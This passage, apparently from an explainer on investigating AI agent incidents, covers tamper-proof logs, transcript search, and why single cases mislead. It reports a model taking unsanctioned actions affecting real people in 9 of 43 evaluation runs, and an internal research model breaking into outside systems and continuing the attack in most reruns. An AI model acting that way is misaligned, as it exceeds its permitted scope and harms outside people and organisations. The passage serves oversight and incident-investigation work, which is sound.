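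| Command results, stored where the agent can't change them | Confidence that the log is accurate |
| Messages between agents | A trace of who influenced whom |

Someone also has to be able to find the relevant run. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them. Keeping every record has drawbacks, especially when the records contain customers' data, so a company might keep full records for decisions with serious consequences and a random sample of the rest.

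### What one case can show

AISI's incident proved that Mythos 5 can target real people, but a single case can't show how often this happens, and the incidents that reach investigators are not a random sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of that evaluation. The rate could be very different in ordinary work, where the tasks and safeguards differ.

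One run can also make an agent look better than it is. In another incident that Anthropic studied, an internal research model broke into outside systems, realised that they were real and stopped. When the researchers reran the decision, the model continued the attack in most of the other versions. Its restraint in the original may therefore have been luck, although an interviewer might have concluded from it that the model respected real targets.

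If the purchasing agent places a disastrous order, the company should rerun that order to find its likely causes. It should then randomly sample ordinary orders, including ones that turned out well, and test whether the same causes affected them.
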